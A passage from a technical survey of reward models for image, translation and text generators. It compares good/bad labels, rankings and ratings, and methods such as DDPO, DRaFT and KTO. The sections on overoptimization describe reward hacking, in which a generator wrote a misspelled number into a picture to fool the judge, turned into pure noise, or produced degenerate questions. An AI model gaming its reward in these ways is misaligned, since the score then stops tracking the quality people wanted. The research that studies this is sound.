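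Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *IRPO*, combined an image-interpreting model's scores with several other rewards, including closeness to the clean original. Like Park and Kang's denoiser, their restoration network returned one fixed picture per input. They added four adjustable controls to the network and varied them at random, so that they could compare several versions of each picture and train with a policy gradient instead of sending a gradient through the judge. They fine-tuned the network on the 30 per cent of training pictures that it had handled worst. PSNR rose by 0.93 dB on familiar kinds of data and by 3.43 dB on five unfamiliar datasets that the network never trained on. Clean pictures from the source domain can therefore sometimes bring a large gain in a new domain without any feedback from that domain.

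However, general-purpose models may be poor substitutes for human judges when the differences are small. In tests by Song and colleagues, GPT-5.2 agreed with people 52.5 per cent of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 58.8 per cent. A much smaller model matched the human judges only after training on human rankings. Some final tests still use human judges. For *HarnessIR*, published in October 2026, 25 people cast 5,000 votes on restorations of 200 real images, half of which came from a set without clean originals.

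## Good/bad labels compared with rankings and detailed ratings

Park and Kang asked people to label each restored picture good or bad, while Cai et al. and Song et al. asked people to compare several versions of the same picture. Other researchers ask for a score out of five, or ask separate questions about accuracy, clarity and other qualities. The kind of label affects what the reward model can learn and which of its mistakes are easy to miss.

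### The constant that cancels

Reward models for comparisons usually follow the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The reward model gives each output a score r. The probability that a person prefers output 1 to output 2 for the same input is then

P(1 preferred to 2) = exp(r₁) / [exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)]

Training adjusts the scores to make people's actual choices more probable. If "beef tongue" has a score of 1.39 and "language of beef" has −2.20, the formula gives a probability of 0.97 that a waiter prefers "beef tongue".

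Now add a constant c to both scores. It can differ from one input to the next, but it must be the same for all outputs of one input. Since exp(r + c) equals exp(c) · exp(r), the formula becomes

exp(c) · exp(r₁) / [exp(c) · exp(r₁) + exp(c) · exp(r₂)]

and exp(c) cancels. With c = 3, the scores are 4.39 and 0.80, but the probability is still 0.97.

A good/bad classifier scores one output at a time, so nothing cancels. It usually converts the score into a probability with a sigmoid:

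p(good) = 1 / [1 + exp(−r)]

The original scores give "beef tongue" a probability of 0.80 and "language of beef" 0.10. Adding 3 to both scores raises these to 0.99 and 0.69. The classifier therefore has to learn the right constant for each input from the labels.

A comparison model avoids this work, but its scores have no absolute meaning. *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a study from NVIDIA, gives the example of a response with a score of −14.5, which nobody can interpret without the scores of other responses to the same prompt. A model trained only on comparisons cannot detect when every translation of a menu line is unusable. It also could not be used for Levinboim and colleagues' caption filter or Park and Kang's consistency loss, because both need a fixed threshold.

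### Recognising easy inputs

Adding a constant to every score for the same input changes a good/bad classifier's loss, so the classifier can lower its loss by learning which inputs are easy. Suppose waiters accept 90 per cent of the translations of "eau minérale" (mineral water) but only 30 per cent of those of "langue de bœuf". A reward model that uses only the French phrase can predict "good" for every translation of the first and "bad" for every translation of the second. If the two phrases have equal numbers of labels, it will be right 80 per cent of the time. But it gives "ox tongue" and "language of beef" the same score, so it cannot help the generator choose between them.

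Lee and colleagues' labels for Stable Diffusion show how large the effect can be. A model given only the type of prompt could predict "good" for colours and backgrounds and "bad" for counts and combinations. Their published percentages imply that these predictions would match about 65 per cent of the labels, compared with 55 per cent for always predicting "bad". Lee and colleagues tested their reward model on pairs of pictures for the same prompt, where this shortcut would do no better than guessing.

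The constant does not necessarily distort the generator's training. If the reward is the raw score r, the constant cancels because it also appears in Z(x), the sum that rescales the new probabilities. But the reward model can have a low loss even when it has learnt little about the differences between outputs.

Labelling several outputs for each input helps because the reward model cannot then use the input alone to tell good outputs from bad ones. Park and Kang had only one label for each noisy picture, so their reward model may have learnt partly to recognise difficult pictures. They do not report testing this.

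### Twenty-four pairs from ten labels

Suppose a waiter judges ten translations of one menu line and marks four good and six bad. Each good translation should rank above each bad one, which gives 4 × 6 = 24 ordered pairs. Ten translations form 45 pairs, so the labels leave 21 undecided, of which 6 are pairs of good translations and 15 are pairs of bad ones. If "beef tongue" and "ox tongue" are both marked good, the labels do not show which the waiter would rather see on the menu.

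Still, the waiter produces 24 pairs with only ten taps. Ranking all ten translations by comparing two at a time can take 22 or more comparisons, and the waiter has to read two translations for each.

However, the 24 pairs are not independent evidence. If the waiter taps "good" by mistake on a bad translation, six of the pairs are wrong. Pairs that combine different people's labels are also less reliable, because a lenient waiter may accept a translation that is worse than one a strict waiter rejects.

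A waiter's full ranking of ten translations orders all 45 pairs but doesn't show which translations are good and which are bad. The waiter might be willing to print all ten or none.

### The case for each kind of label

*Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) supports single-output labels, arguing that people who use a chatbot, a summariser or a commercial translation system can realistically judge only the one output they see. Wang and colleagues add that restaurant reviewers usually describe one restaurant without comparing it with another. They also point out that a judge who sees two responses may favour one because of its position. They prefer yes/no answers to five-point scales because people disagree about what separates a 3 from a 4.

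Ziegler and colleagues chose comparisons after trying ratings from 1 to 10. Good labellers often used the scale differently from one another, so the researchers had to adjust the scores. When most scores were 7 or 8, careless labellers could pass the quality checks with simple strategies. Scores also drifted during training as labellers got used to the changing outputs.

A good/bad label has only one boundary, but where raters draw it can also drift, as may have happened with Sun and colleagues' cell images. Raters comparing outputs don't need a shared boundary, and they can rank one good output above another.

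### Ratings and choices for translated talks

The eBay researchers blamed unreliable star ratings for their poor results. In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) then tested whether people judge translations more reliably by rating them or by comparing them. Their generator had been trained on 5.9 million German-English sentence pairs of general text, and they wanted to adapt it to TED talks.

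The researchers translated 400 sentences from the talks, once with this generator and once with a version also trained on translated talks. Sixteen students rated the 800 translations from 1 to 5. In a separate task, fourteen students chose the better translation in each pair or stated no preference. Some items appeared twice to check whether each person answered consistently.

The table measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

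| Measure | Five-point ratings | Pairwise choices |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between raters | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Agreement of raters with themselves | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Reward model's rank correlation with TER (further below zero is better) | −0.22 | −0.13 |
| BLEU after fine-tuning (27.0 before) | 28.1 | 27.8 |

Raters agreed with each other no more on comparisons than on ratings. Individual raters seemed more consistent with themselves when comparing, but the difference was not statistically significant. The students found comparisons slightly easier, giving them an average of 5.7 on a ten-point scale of ease, against 4.8 for ratings. They had trouble with pairs of similar translations that both contained errors. A "no preference" answer did not show whether both translations were good or both were bad.

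Kreutzer and colleagues corrected for strict and lenient raters by subtracting each person's average rating and dividing by the spread of that person's ratings, which raised agreement between raters to 0.28. This correction needs many ratings from each person, so it would not work for users who each give only one rating.

The reward model learnt more from the ratings, and it improved the generator more when trained on them. Using the ratings directly as the reward reached only 27.5 BLEU. Training a reward model on 800 rated translations produced a gain that 148,000 star ratings had not produced at eBay. But this gain was small compared with the gain from having a program score every sampled translation against a reference, which brought the generator to 32.5 BLEU.

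The experiment is not a pure test of adaptation without reference outputs, because half of the rated translations came from the version that had trained on translated talks. The reward models also trained on about 90,000 automatically scored translations of general text. The raters gave 800 ratings on a five-point scale, not good/bad labels, and made only 400 comparisons. The study therefore shows that comparisons are not always more reliable than judgements of single outputs, but it does not show that good/bad labels would have done as well as ratings.

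### The best of four summaries

Ziegler and colleagues showed labellers four outputs at a time so that they had to read the story or article only once. Their reward model extended the Bradley-Terry formula to four options:

P(output b is best) = exp(r_b) / the sum of exp(r) over all four outputs

A constant specific to the input also cancels here. Each choice of the best of four outputs determines the order of three of the six pairs, since the winner ranks above the other three.

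The labels were noisy. Two labellers picked the same output 38 per cent of the time for the positive-sounding story continuations and 46 per cent of the time for summaries of Reddit posts. Random choices would agree 25 per cent of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other about 61 per cent of the time. Even so, people preferred the continuations from a model fine-tuned on 5,000 choices to the original model's in 88 per cent of cases for positive stories and 86 per cent for vivid descriptions. Models fine-tuned on 20,000 choices did about equally well.

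For the summaries, the same procedure rewarded copying. The labellers preferred the fine-tuned model to a model trained on human-written summaries in 97 per cent of cases for Reddit posts and 80 per cent for news. But they preferred a program that copied the first three sentences to the fine-tuned model in 55 per cent of cases for Reddit posts and 60 per cent for news. Copying also made the summaries more accurate. When the researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind, the fine-tuned model was accurate on 26 Reddit posts and 29 news articles, compared with 6 of each for the original model.

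When people compare summaries of the same article, the reward model gains nothing by recognising an easy article. It can still gain by recognising copied sentences, because some summaries of an article copy more than others. Good/bad labels would have had the same problem if the labellers had applied the same test. Ziegler and colleagues thought the task was difficult partly because labellers had to weigh accuracy, grammar, coverage and repetition in a single choice. They suggested asking people to describe or correct a problem with the summary.

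### Rankings of pictures

In *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) used rankings to train a general reward model for pictures. Annotators saw four to nine pictures for a prompt written by a real user. They rated each picture from 1 to 7 for its match to the prompt, its fidelity and its overall quality, then sorted the pictures into five slots from best to worst. Each slot could hold at most two pictures, so nine pictures produced at most 32 ordered pairs out of a possible 36.

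The written instructions included rules for resolving common conflicts, such as ranking a less toxic picture above one that matched the prompt better. After two months, the researchers had 136,892 pairs for 8,878 prompts.

The ratings confirm that some prompts are easier than others. Pictures for abstract prompts had the lowest average ratings, while pictures of plants and of indoor and outdoor scenes scored well. Xu and colleagues trained their reward model on the differences between pictures for the same prompt, so it could not improve its predictions by giving all outdoor scenes higher scores.

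On new prompts, the reward model scored the annotators' preferred picture higher in 65.1 per cent of pairs, compared with 54.8 per cent for CLIP. Annotators agreed with one another 65.3 per cent of the time, so the model predicted an annotator's choice about as well as another annotator did. Increasing the training set from 1,000 prompts to 8,000 raised its accuracy by only two percentage points.

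Lee and colleagues' reward model, trained on good/bad labels, matched human judgements in about 80 per cent of pairs. The test was whether a picture had the right count, colour or background, which people agree on more easily than overall quality, so the result does not mean that good/bad labels are better.

Xu and colleagues also fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 with Lee and colleagues' reward-weighted rule. In human comparisons on real users' prompts, the result won 39.5 per cent of the time against the original generator, while a method that sent the gradient through the reward model won 58.8 per cent. Both methods used ImageReward's scores, so the experiment compares ways of updating the generator, not kinds of label. Xu and colleagues attributed the rule's poor result to its weights, which lie between 0 and 1 and so let poor pictures keep some positive influence. That would be a greater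 problem with varied prompts for which even the best picture is poor.

### Scores for separate qualities

More detailed labels can help by showing why an output is bad, which a single good/bad label does not do. *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down* (Collins, Kim and colleagues, 2024) found that this benefit depends on asking about the right qualities.

Nine people rated each of about 5,000 pictures from 1 to 4 on how well it suited a purpose such as a phone background or a T-shirt. One reward model learnt to predict the average rating directly. Another learnt to predict up to 12 separate qualities, such as whether the picture was distorted, bright or funny, and combined them into an overall score. A model called PaLI, rather than people, labelled these qualities.

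The simpler reward model predicted the human ratings better. Each reward model then selected pictures for new raters to compare. The raters preferred the simpler model's choice 25.6 per cent of the time and the detailed model's choice 24.9 per cent of the time, and were unsure in the remaining cases.

Questions about separate qualities were also often unhelpful. Raters were unsure which picture was funnier 98.6 per cent of the time, and which was more disturbing 83.2 per cent of the time. An overall comparison took 53 seconds on average, while the eight questions about picture quality took 186 seconds in total.

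Collins and colleagues then used a fixed set of their own rules to label pictures good or bad, based on whether they were photorealistic, visually compelling and chaotic. This time the detailed reward model did better than one trained only on the good/bad labels, as long as it learnt those three qualities. Adding other qualities helped little, and using only the wrong ones made its predictions much worse.

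PaLI's labels may not match human opinion, which could explain the poor result on real ratings. Despite the study's title, its simple label was an average of many ratings rather than one person's thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The practical lesson from the study is that a developer needs evidence that a quality matters before paying people to label it.

### Yes/no questions about named qualities

Wang and colleagues kept the yes/no answer but attached it to a named quality, such as "accuracy of information: yes" or "code readability: no". A language model extracted these labels from paragraphs that more than 7,000 people had written about responses to 40,821 prompts, and it had to quote the supporting words for each label. The researchers dropped the 13.8 per cent of answers that were "partially" and kept only qualities that all the annotators of a response had mentioned. When three volunteers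 checked 126 examples, a majority agreed with the extracted label in 88.9 per cent of them.

The reward model receives the prompt, the response and the name of a quality. Its score is

log P(yes) − log P(no)

The researchers compared the reward model trained on good/bad labels with reward models trained on other labels for the same prompts and responses. They measured how often each model scored the better response higher on two tests, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, which are mainly about correctness.

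| Training labels | RM-Bench (%) | JudgeBench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons (Bradley-Terry) | 78.5 | 68.9 |
| One yes/no label for helpfulness | 79.9 | 71.4 |
| Named qualities, always asking about accuracy | 81.9 | 70.9 |
| Named qualities, asking about a quality chosen for each type of task | 83.6 | 76.3 |

The first two rows are nearly a direct test of comparisons against good/bad labels, and the reward model trained on good/bad labels did slightly better. It was more accurate on RM-Bench's hard cases (72.2 against 64.2 per cent) and less accurate on the easy ones (85.3 against 89.2). But the researchers used a helpfulness label only when all three annotators fell on the same side of the good/bad cutoff, so part of the advantage may come from leaving out disputed cases.

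Most of the gain on JudgeBench depends on choosing the right question at test time. For reasoning problems, the researchers asked about "ethical compliance", an odd choice that a developer might not make without seeing the answers.

They also fine-tuned Qwen3-32B, a language model from Alibaba. Its score on Arena Hard v2, a set of difficult user questions, rose from 44.0 to 55.6 with the reward model for named qualities and to 47.5 with the comparison model. Only the reward model for named qualities wrote out its reasoning before it answered, so the labels may not explain the whole difference in scores. Another language model judged the results, so the gain in human approval is unknown.

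### Matching the label to the task

Good/bad labels suit tasks with a clear standard, such as whether a recording contains the right sounds or a cell has the right kind of nucleus. They are also the practical choice when each person sees only one output. They work better than comparisons in a new domain where every output may be unusable, because people comparing the outputs would still have to mark one as better. Labelling several outputs per input makes the labels more informative.

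Good/bad labels become less useful as the generator improves. If nine out of ten outputs are good, the labels give only 9 pairs in which one output is rated above the other, and if all ten are good, they give none. Comparisons are more useful in these cases, and also for judging style, beauty and fine detail, where quality is a matter of degree.

Five-point ratings make most sense when the same few people each judge many outputs, because the developer can then correct for strict and lenient raters. Separate yes/no questions suit tasks whose criteria experts already know, if the judges have time to answer every question.

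A developer can also collect both kinds of label with little extra effort. After choosing the better of two outputs, a person can mark whether it is good enough to use. This adds the boundary between good and bad that Bradley-Terry scores lack, while the comparison still captures finer differences in quality.

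## Ways of updating the generator, and how the score comes apart from quality

Developers can use the same reward scores to update a generator in several ways. Suppose the menu translator writes four translations of one line, and the reward model scores them 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. Reward-weighted likelihood uses the scores as weights, so training pushes up the probability of all four translations, with nine times as much weight on the best as on the worst. A policy gradient first subtracts a baseline from each score. If the baseline is the average score, 0.5, the weights become 0.4, 0.3, −0.3 and −0.4, so training pushes up the probability of the first two translations and pushes down that of the last two.

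### What the baseline changes

A policy gradient adjusts the generator in the direction

average over sampled outputs of (r − b) · gradient of log new(y | x)

where r is the score and b is the baseline. If the four translations were the only possible ones, and every training step used all of them in proportion to their current probabilities, the baseline would make no difference. Probabilities must add up to 1, so pushing the good translations up harder than the bad ones already lowers the bad ones.

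In practice, a batch contains only a few of the possible outputs. Suppose it contains only the translations that scored 0.2 and 0.1. Reward weighting makes both more probable and the good translations missing from the batch less probable, whereas a policy gradient with a baseline of 0.5 makes both sampled translations less probable.

The rules also lead to different results. If the old generator gave each of the four translations a probability of 0.25, reward weighting on its outputs changes the probabilities to 0.45, 0.40, 0.10 and 0.05, with an average score of 0.75. A policy gradient keeps sampling from the changing generator and, without a penalty, continues until the best translation has all the probability and the average score is 0.9. A second round of reward weighting, on fresh samples, raises the average to 0.83. In the ideal case, n rounds give the same result as fine-tuning once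 on the logarithm of the scores with a KL penalty of β = 1/n.

### Policy gradients over denoising steps

A policy gradient needs the probability of each output. A language model can calculate this token by token, but a diffusion model produces a picture through dozens of denoising steps, and many different paths lead to the same picture, so the picture's probability is hard to calculate. Black, Janner and colleagues avoided this problem in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) by treating each denoising step as a separate decision, a method they called denoising diffusion policy optimisation (DDPO).

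At each step, the network predicts an average for the next, slightly cleaner picture, and the sampler adds random noise with a known standard deviation σ. The probability of one step is therefore easy to calculate:

log p(next picture | current picture, prompt) = −|next picture − predicted average|² / (2σ²) + constant

DDPO multiplies the reward of the finished picture by the gradient of this quantity, summed over all the steps. Training moves each predicted average towards the picture the sampler drew at that step if the finished picture scores above the baseline, and away from it if the finished picture scores below.

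Black and colleagues used 50 denoising steps and collected 256 pictures per round. They kept a separate running average of the rewards for each prompt as the baseline. This removes the constant that a good/bad classifier can learn for easy prompts, so an easy prompt doesn't by itself increase the credit given to a picture.

The faster version updates the generator four times per round. The first update changes the generator, so each later update multiplies a step's contribution by the step's probability under the new generator divided by its probability under the old one, which made the pictures. Limiting this ratio removes the incentive to move far from the old generator.

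The researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on several rewards, including the size of the compressed picture file and a beauty score from a model trained on 176,000 human ratings. On these rewards, DDPO scored higher than reward weighting for the same number of scored pictures. Sampling more often improved reward weighting up to a point, but it still scored lower than DDPO. Lee and colleagues' method for Stable Diffusion corresponds to a single round of reward weighting.

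Another reward measured how closely each picture's description, written by the image-describing model LLaVA, matched the prompt. The original generator never succeeded with some prompts, such as "a dolphin riding a bike", but it learnt to follow them by training on other animals and activities. A generator can therefore learn to handle an input for which it starts with no good outputs, if it succeeds on related ones. Nearly all the pictures also became more like cartoons, although nobody had asked for that. Black and colleagues report reward scores and sample pictures rather than human votes, so their comparison mainly shows that DDPO is better at raising the score.

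Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *DPOK*, developed a similar policy gradient at the same time and did ask people. They used ImageReward, the reward model that Xu and colleagues had trained on human rankings, and added a KL penalty. The exact KL divergence between the finished pictures is as hard to calculate as their probabilities, but it cannot exceed the sum of the divergences at each step. When the old and new generators use the same σ, the divergence for one step is

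|new predicted average − old predicted average|² / (2σ²)

so the penalty is cheap to calculate.

Fan and colleagues compared DPOK with reward weighting on four prompts, such as "Four wolves in the park". Each method used 20,000 pictures per prompt and a penalty for departing from the old generator. Eight raters preferred DPOK's pictures for both quality and how well they matched the prompt. Reward weighting often produced unnaturally strong colours, as it had for Lee and colleagues.

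The human test covered only prompts that the generators had trained on. When Fan and colleagues trained on 183 varied prompts at once, the average ImageReward score rose from 0.13 to 0.58 and a separate beauty score stayed about the same. This part of the study had no human judges.

The policy gradient works with any score, including one from a program whose inner workings are unknown. A common newer version is GRPO, or group relative policy optimisation, which *Understanding Sampler Stochasticity in Training Diffusion Models for RLHF* (2025) discusses alongside DDPO. GRPO's baseline is the average score of a group of outputs for the same input, as with the four translations. For diffusion models, the main drawback of the policy gradient is that it requires computation at every denoising step. In an experiment in *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), memory limits restricted the DDPO calculation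 to two steps per picture.

### Sending the gradient back through the denoising steps

Park and Kang's denoiser produced its image in one pass, so they could backpropagate the gradient through the reward model into the generator. With a diffusion model, the gradient also has to go back through the denoising steps, which takes a lot of memory and can be numerically unstable.

Xu and colleagues shortened the path with reward feedback learning (ReFL). Their generator used 40 denoising steps, and the program could estimate the finished picture at any of them. ImageReward gave low scores to all estimates from the first 15 steps, but after 30 steps its scores generally distinguished good pictures from bad ones. ReFL therefore runs the generator normally until a random point in the last ten steps, estimates the finished picture from there, and sends the gradient back through only that step. Continued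 training on ordinary captioned pictures keeps the generator from changing too much.

*Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023) introduced DRaFT, which can send the gradient through the whole sampling process or only its last K steps. According to the handbook *Generative Diffusion Modeling* (2024), sending it through a single step makes much better use of each sample. But Xu and colleagues found that always using the last step made training very unstable in their set-up. The best step may depend on the sampler and the other training settings.

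The survey *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025) reports that DRaFT reached higher rewards than policy gradients, and did so faster. DRaFT uses the reward's gradient, which gives more detailed guidance than a single score but requires a reward that changes smoothly with the picture.

In a study of pictures with several kinds of objects, Niu, Tang and colleagues combined an object detector's confidence with the number of objects it found. The count changes only in whole numbers, so it has no gradient. The gradient from the confidence score can make an existing lion easier to recognise, but it cannot directly make the generator add a second one.

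A detailed gradient also makes the reward model easier to fool. For the prompts "bear", "dog" and "mouse", the DRaFT study used reward gradients to make pictures designed to be classified as cats.

### Steering the generator without changing it

A developer can also leave the generator as it is and use the reward model while each picture is forming. By Bayes' rule, the direction that makes a noisy picture more probable among *good* pictures is the sum of two gradients:

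gradient of log p(picture | good) = gradient of log p(picture) + gradient of log p(good | picture)

The diffusion model already supplies the first term, and the reward model supplies the second. Adding them at every denoising step is meant to produce samples from the old generator's distribution conditioned on "good", which is also the target distribution of fine-tuning on log p(good) at β = 1.

Yoon and colleagues (2023), in *Censored Sampling of Diffusion Models Using 3 Minutes of Human Feedback*, used this approach to stop a generator from occasionally producing unwanted images. People labelled images as acceptable or unacceptable, and a few minutes of labelling was enough to train a useful reward model. Most of the fine-tuning studies used thousands of labels, but this task was narrower, because the generator already produced acceptable images and only had to avoid a recognisable fault.

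The reward model must score half-finished, noisy pictures, which people rarely label. One solution is to train it on noisy copies of the labelled pictures. Another, called universal guidance, is to score an estimate of the finished picture at each step.

Black and colleagues compared universal guidance with DDPO on 50 pictures of a wolf. The average beauty score was 5.95 for the original generator, 6.14 with guidance and 6.63 after DDPO. Guidance took almost two minutes per picture and the fine-tuned generator took four seconds, a difference that matters for any generator with many users. The comparison covers one prompt and one set of recommended settings, and a higher beauty score doesn't necessarily mean a better picture.

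A developer can switch steering off or replace the reward model without retraining the generator. Errors also cannot build up over rounds of training, although a faulty reward model can still spoil individual pictures.

### Training on good/bad labels without a reward model

Some methods skip the reward model and train the generator directly on the labels. They build on the formula for the best generator under a KL penalty. Rearranging that formula gives

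r(x, y) = β · log[new(y | x) / old(y | x)] + β · log Z(x)

The change in an output's probability therefore implies a reward. If fine-tuning has doubled the probability of "ox tongue", that output has a higher implied reward than one whose probability has stayed the same.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in 2023, uses this idea with comparison labels. The term with Z(x) is the same for both outputs in a comparison, so it cancels, as any constant added to both scores does in the Bradley-Terry model. With a single good/bad label, there is no second output to cancel the term, so the developer needs another way to decide how large a rise in probability counts as "good".

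Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) proposed a solution in *KTO*, short for Kahneman-Tversky optimisation. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had described how people judge gains and losses from a reference point. KTO compares each output's log-ratio, ρ = log(new/old), with a reference point z, which is an estimate of how far the generator as a whole has moved from its starting point. The loss is

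for a good output: λ_good · [1 − σ(β · (ρ − z))]

for a bad output: λ_bad · [1 − σ(β · (z − ρ))]

Here σ is the sigmoid function, not the standard deviation used for diffusion models, and the two λs are weights. Suppose fine-tuning has doubled the probability of "ox tongue", so ρ is 0.69. If z is 0.2 and β and both weights are 1, the loss is 0.38 if a waiter marked the translation good and 0.62 if they marked it bad. Training lowers the loss by raising ρ for good outputs and lowering ρ for bad ones.

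In theory, z is the KL divergence between the new and old generators. To save time, KTO estimates it by pairing inputs with outputs that belong to other inputs in the same batch. It then averages the log-ratios of these pairs and replaces a negative average with zero. If training simply raises the probability of everything that looks like an answer, z rises too and the loss hardly improves.

The sigmoid is steepest where ρ equals z and almost flat where the two are far apart. KTO therefore learns little from an output whose probability has already moved a long way in either direction. This limits the damage from a wrong label, but it can also mean that a correct label has little effect if it is hard to learn.

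The weights compensate for unequal numbers of labels. If a company has 1,000 good labels and 9,000 bad ones, it can set λ_good to 9 and λ_bad to 1 so that both groups have the same total weight. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving the good labels as much total weight as the bad ones, or somewhat more.

"KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization" reports that KTO matched or outperformed methods that train on comparisons between two outputs, on language models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. KTO also did well when up to 90 per cent of the good examples were discarded. However, many of the labels came from splitting comparisons, with the preferred output marked good and the other bad. A person judging each output on its own might have marked both bad.

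In *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, Jung, Han and colleagues (2024) treat β · ρ as the raw score of a good/bad classifier and train the generator with the ordinary classifier loss, cross-entropy. For a good output and a bad output of the same input, this loss is always higher than the DPO loss, so reducing it lowers an upper bound on the DPO loss.

Subtracting a suitable constant from both scores lowers the cross-entropy, which is an upper bound on the DPO loss. If the good output scores 2 and the bad output scores 1, the DPO loss is 0.31 and the cross-entropy is 1.44. Subtracting the average score, 1.5, reduces the cross-entropy to 0.95. In practice, the method subtracts an average over many outputs, since most inputs have only one output. Jung and colleagues report results similar to DPO's when they split comparisons into separate labels, and good results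 on a dataset of ratings for real users' queries.

Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues (2024) adapted KTO to diffusion models for pictures in *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility*. Their method, Diffusion-KTO, replaces the probability of a finished picture with quantities they can calculate at each denoising step. They report that it did better than a version of DPO for diffusion models in both human judgements and automatic scores. They also derived their good/bad labels from comparisons.

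With all three methods, the developer doesn't have to train a second model, and the generator has no reward model to exploit. But the methods learn only from outputs that people have labelled. Without a reward model, the menu company could not use its many unlabelled menu lines, choose the best of several translations or filter out poor ones. Liao and colleagues' sound generator, which did have a reward model, gained from clips that only that model had scored. The developer can still calculate ρ for a new output, but ρ measures how fine-tuning changed the generator, so it is not an independent check on the output's quality.

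### Why a frozen reward model fails under pressure

A reward model gives some bad outputs high scores, and fine-tuning pushes the generator towards them. Suppose that one output in a thousand is bad but scores 0.99, while the good outputs never score above 0.95. These bad outputs hardly affect the reward model's accuracy on a random sample. If the developer picks the highest-scoring of 16 outputs, the chance of picking one of them is 1.6 per cent, but with 1,000 outputs it is 63 per cent. Fine-tuning can go further than this kind of selection, by making such outputs common or by leading to new high-scoring bad outputs that the old generator would never have produced.

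Hosking and Riedel (2019), in *Evaluating Rewards for Question Generation Models*, saw this in a program that wrote questions about a given answer in a text. They fine-tuned it with a policy gradient on two automatic scores. One was the question's probability under a language model, and the other was whether a question-answering system could answer it correctly. They then added a discriminator, which estimated whether a person had written the question, and kept updating it during training. Three workers rated 300 questions from 1 to 5.

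| Questions | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 3.34 | 3.12 |
| Fine-tuned on the two automatic scores | 3.05 | 2.75 |
| Fine-tuned on these and the updated discriminator | 2.89 | 2.82 |
| Written by people | 4.67 | 4.72 |

Both automatic scores improved, but the questions got worse. When Hosking and Riedel used only the question-answering score, the program wrote "who in anglicans?", which points to the location of the answer without asking a proper question. The automatic scores still identified most of the worst questions, so they suggested using the scores as a filter. They didn't use a reward model trained on human verdicts, but the same problem arises with such models. Training with the reward loss alone made Park and Kang's denoiser worse, and a chatbot trained on users' heart reactions began to say "bye" too often.

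More rounds of training can also make the problem worse. Xu and colleagues tested RAFT, which repeatedly fine-tunes a generator on its own highest-scoring pictures, using ImageReward as the reward model throughout. In human comparisons with the original generator, the fine-tuned one won 49.9 per cent of the time after one round, 30.9 per cent after two and 21.0 per cent after three. Xu and colleagues attributed the decline to overfitting.

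### Stopping early and limiting the distance

Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied this decline systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human judgements would have been too expensive for so many measurements, so they used a large reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, optimised a language model against each of them, and scored the results with the large model. The small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell.

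When they picked the best of n outputs, the true gain followed the curve

gain = d · (a − b · d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original generator, and a and b depend on the reward model. The gain is highest at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance. Larger reward models and more training labels delayed the fall. For policy gradients the curve had a slightly different shape, with log d in place of the second d.

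A developer needs human judgements to see this curve, because the reward model's score does not show when quality has peaked. In these experiments, a KL penalty had no real advantage over stopping early. Fan and colleagues got better-looking pictures with their penalty, while training without it could produce strong colours and unnatural shapes. But they tested this on a single prompt, and they do not report comparing the penalised generator with an unpenalised one stopped when its quality peaked.

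Black and colleagues stopped early, inspecting the pictures and choosing the last version of each generator before it began to deteriorate. Without this check, a generator rewarded for large picture files eventually produced pure noise. Another, rewarded for drawing the right number of animals, learnt to write the number into the picture. One picture showed eight turtles under the words "sixx ttutttas", and LLaVA apparently read the text instead of counting the turtles.

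A second score that isn't used in training can give some warning that the first no longer tracks quality. Black and colleagues trained a generator on ImageReward for four prompts and also tracked the beauty score of its pictures. For "four wolves in the park", the beauty score dropped within 25,000 scored pictures. This check works only if the two scoring models make different mistakes, so having people judge a few pictures at regular intervals would be more reliable.

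### Asking how confident the reward model is

Another remedy is to lower the score when the reward model's confidence seems low. Kim, Jeong and colleagues tested this in *Confidence-aware Reward Optimization for Fine-tuning Text-to-Image Models*. Their method, TextNorm, scores a picture with its true prompt and with several similar but wrong ones, then uses these scores to calculate the probability of the true prompt, which becomes the adjusted score. Lee and colleagues had used the same formula to train their reward model, but TextNorm applies it to reward models that are already trained.

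Suppose a picture scores 0.8 for "three dogs" and the formula's constant T is 0.1. If the picture scores only 0.5 for "four dogs", the adjusted score is 0.95. If it scores 0.85 for "four dogs", the adjusted score drops to 0.38, because the original 0.8 mostly reflected the presence of dogs, not their number.

Kim and colleagues also combined two reward models, ImageReward and PickScore, another model trained on human preferences. For some prompts they averaged the adjusted scores, and for others they also subtracted a penalty for disagreement:

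average score − λ · variance of the scores

If only one model makes an error, the other gives a lower score and the penalty reduces the reward further. The penalty has no effect if both models make the same error.

The researchers tested the scores on their 27,500 pictures with good/bad labels, measuring how often a good picture outscored a bad one for the same prompt. Guessing would give 50 per cent. PickScore alone reached 76.4 per cent. Adding wrong prompts written by a language model raised this to 78.0, and adding the second reward model raised it to 82.2, so most of the improvement came from using two reward models. Random wrong prompts lowered the figure to 64.1.

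Three people then judged pictures from fine-tuned versions of Stable Diffusion 2.1. With reward weighting, they rated the generator trained on TextNorm's scores better at matching the prompt about twice as often as they rated it worse, and picture quality was similar. With DDPO, this advantage was larger, but picture quality fell.

Kim and colleagues suspected that the labels were responsible, because they had tuned TextNorm with labels that mainly recorded whether a picture matched its prompt. DDPO, the stronger of the two training methods, may have improved this match while making the pictures worse in other ways. A more confident reward model cannot prevent a decline in qualities that the annotators were not asked to judge.

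### Fresh labels where the score is highest

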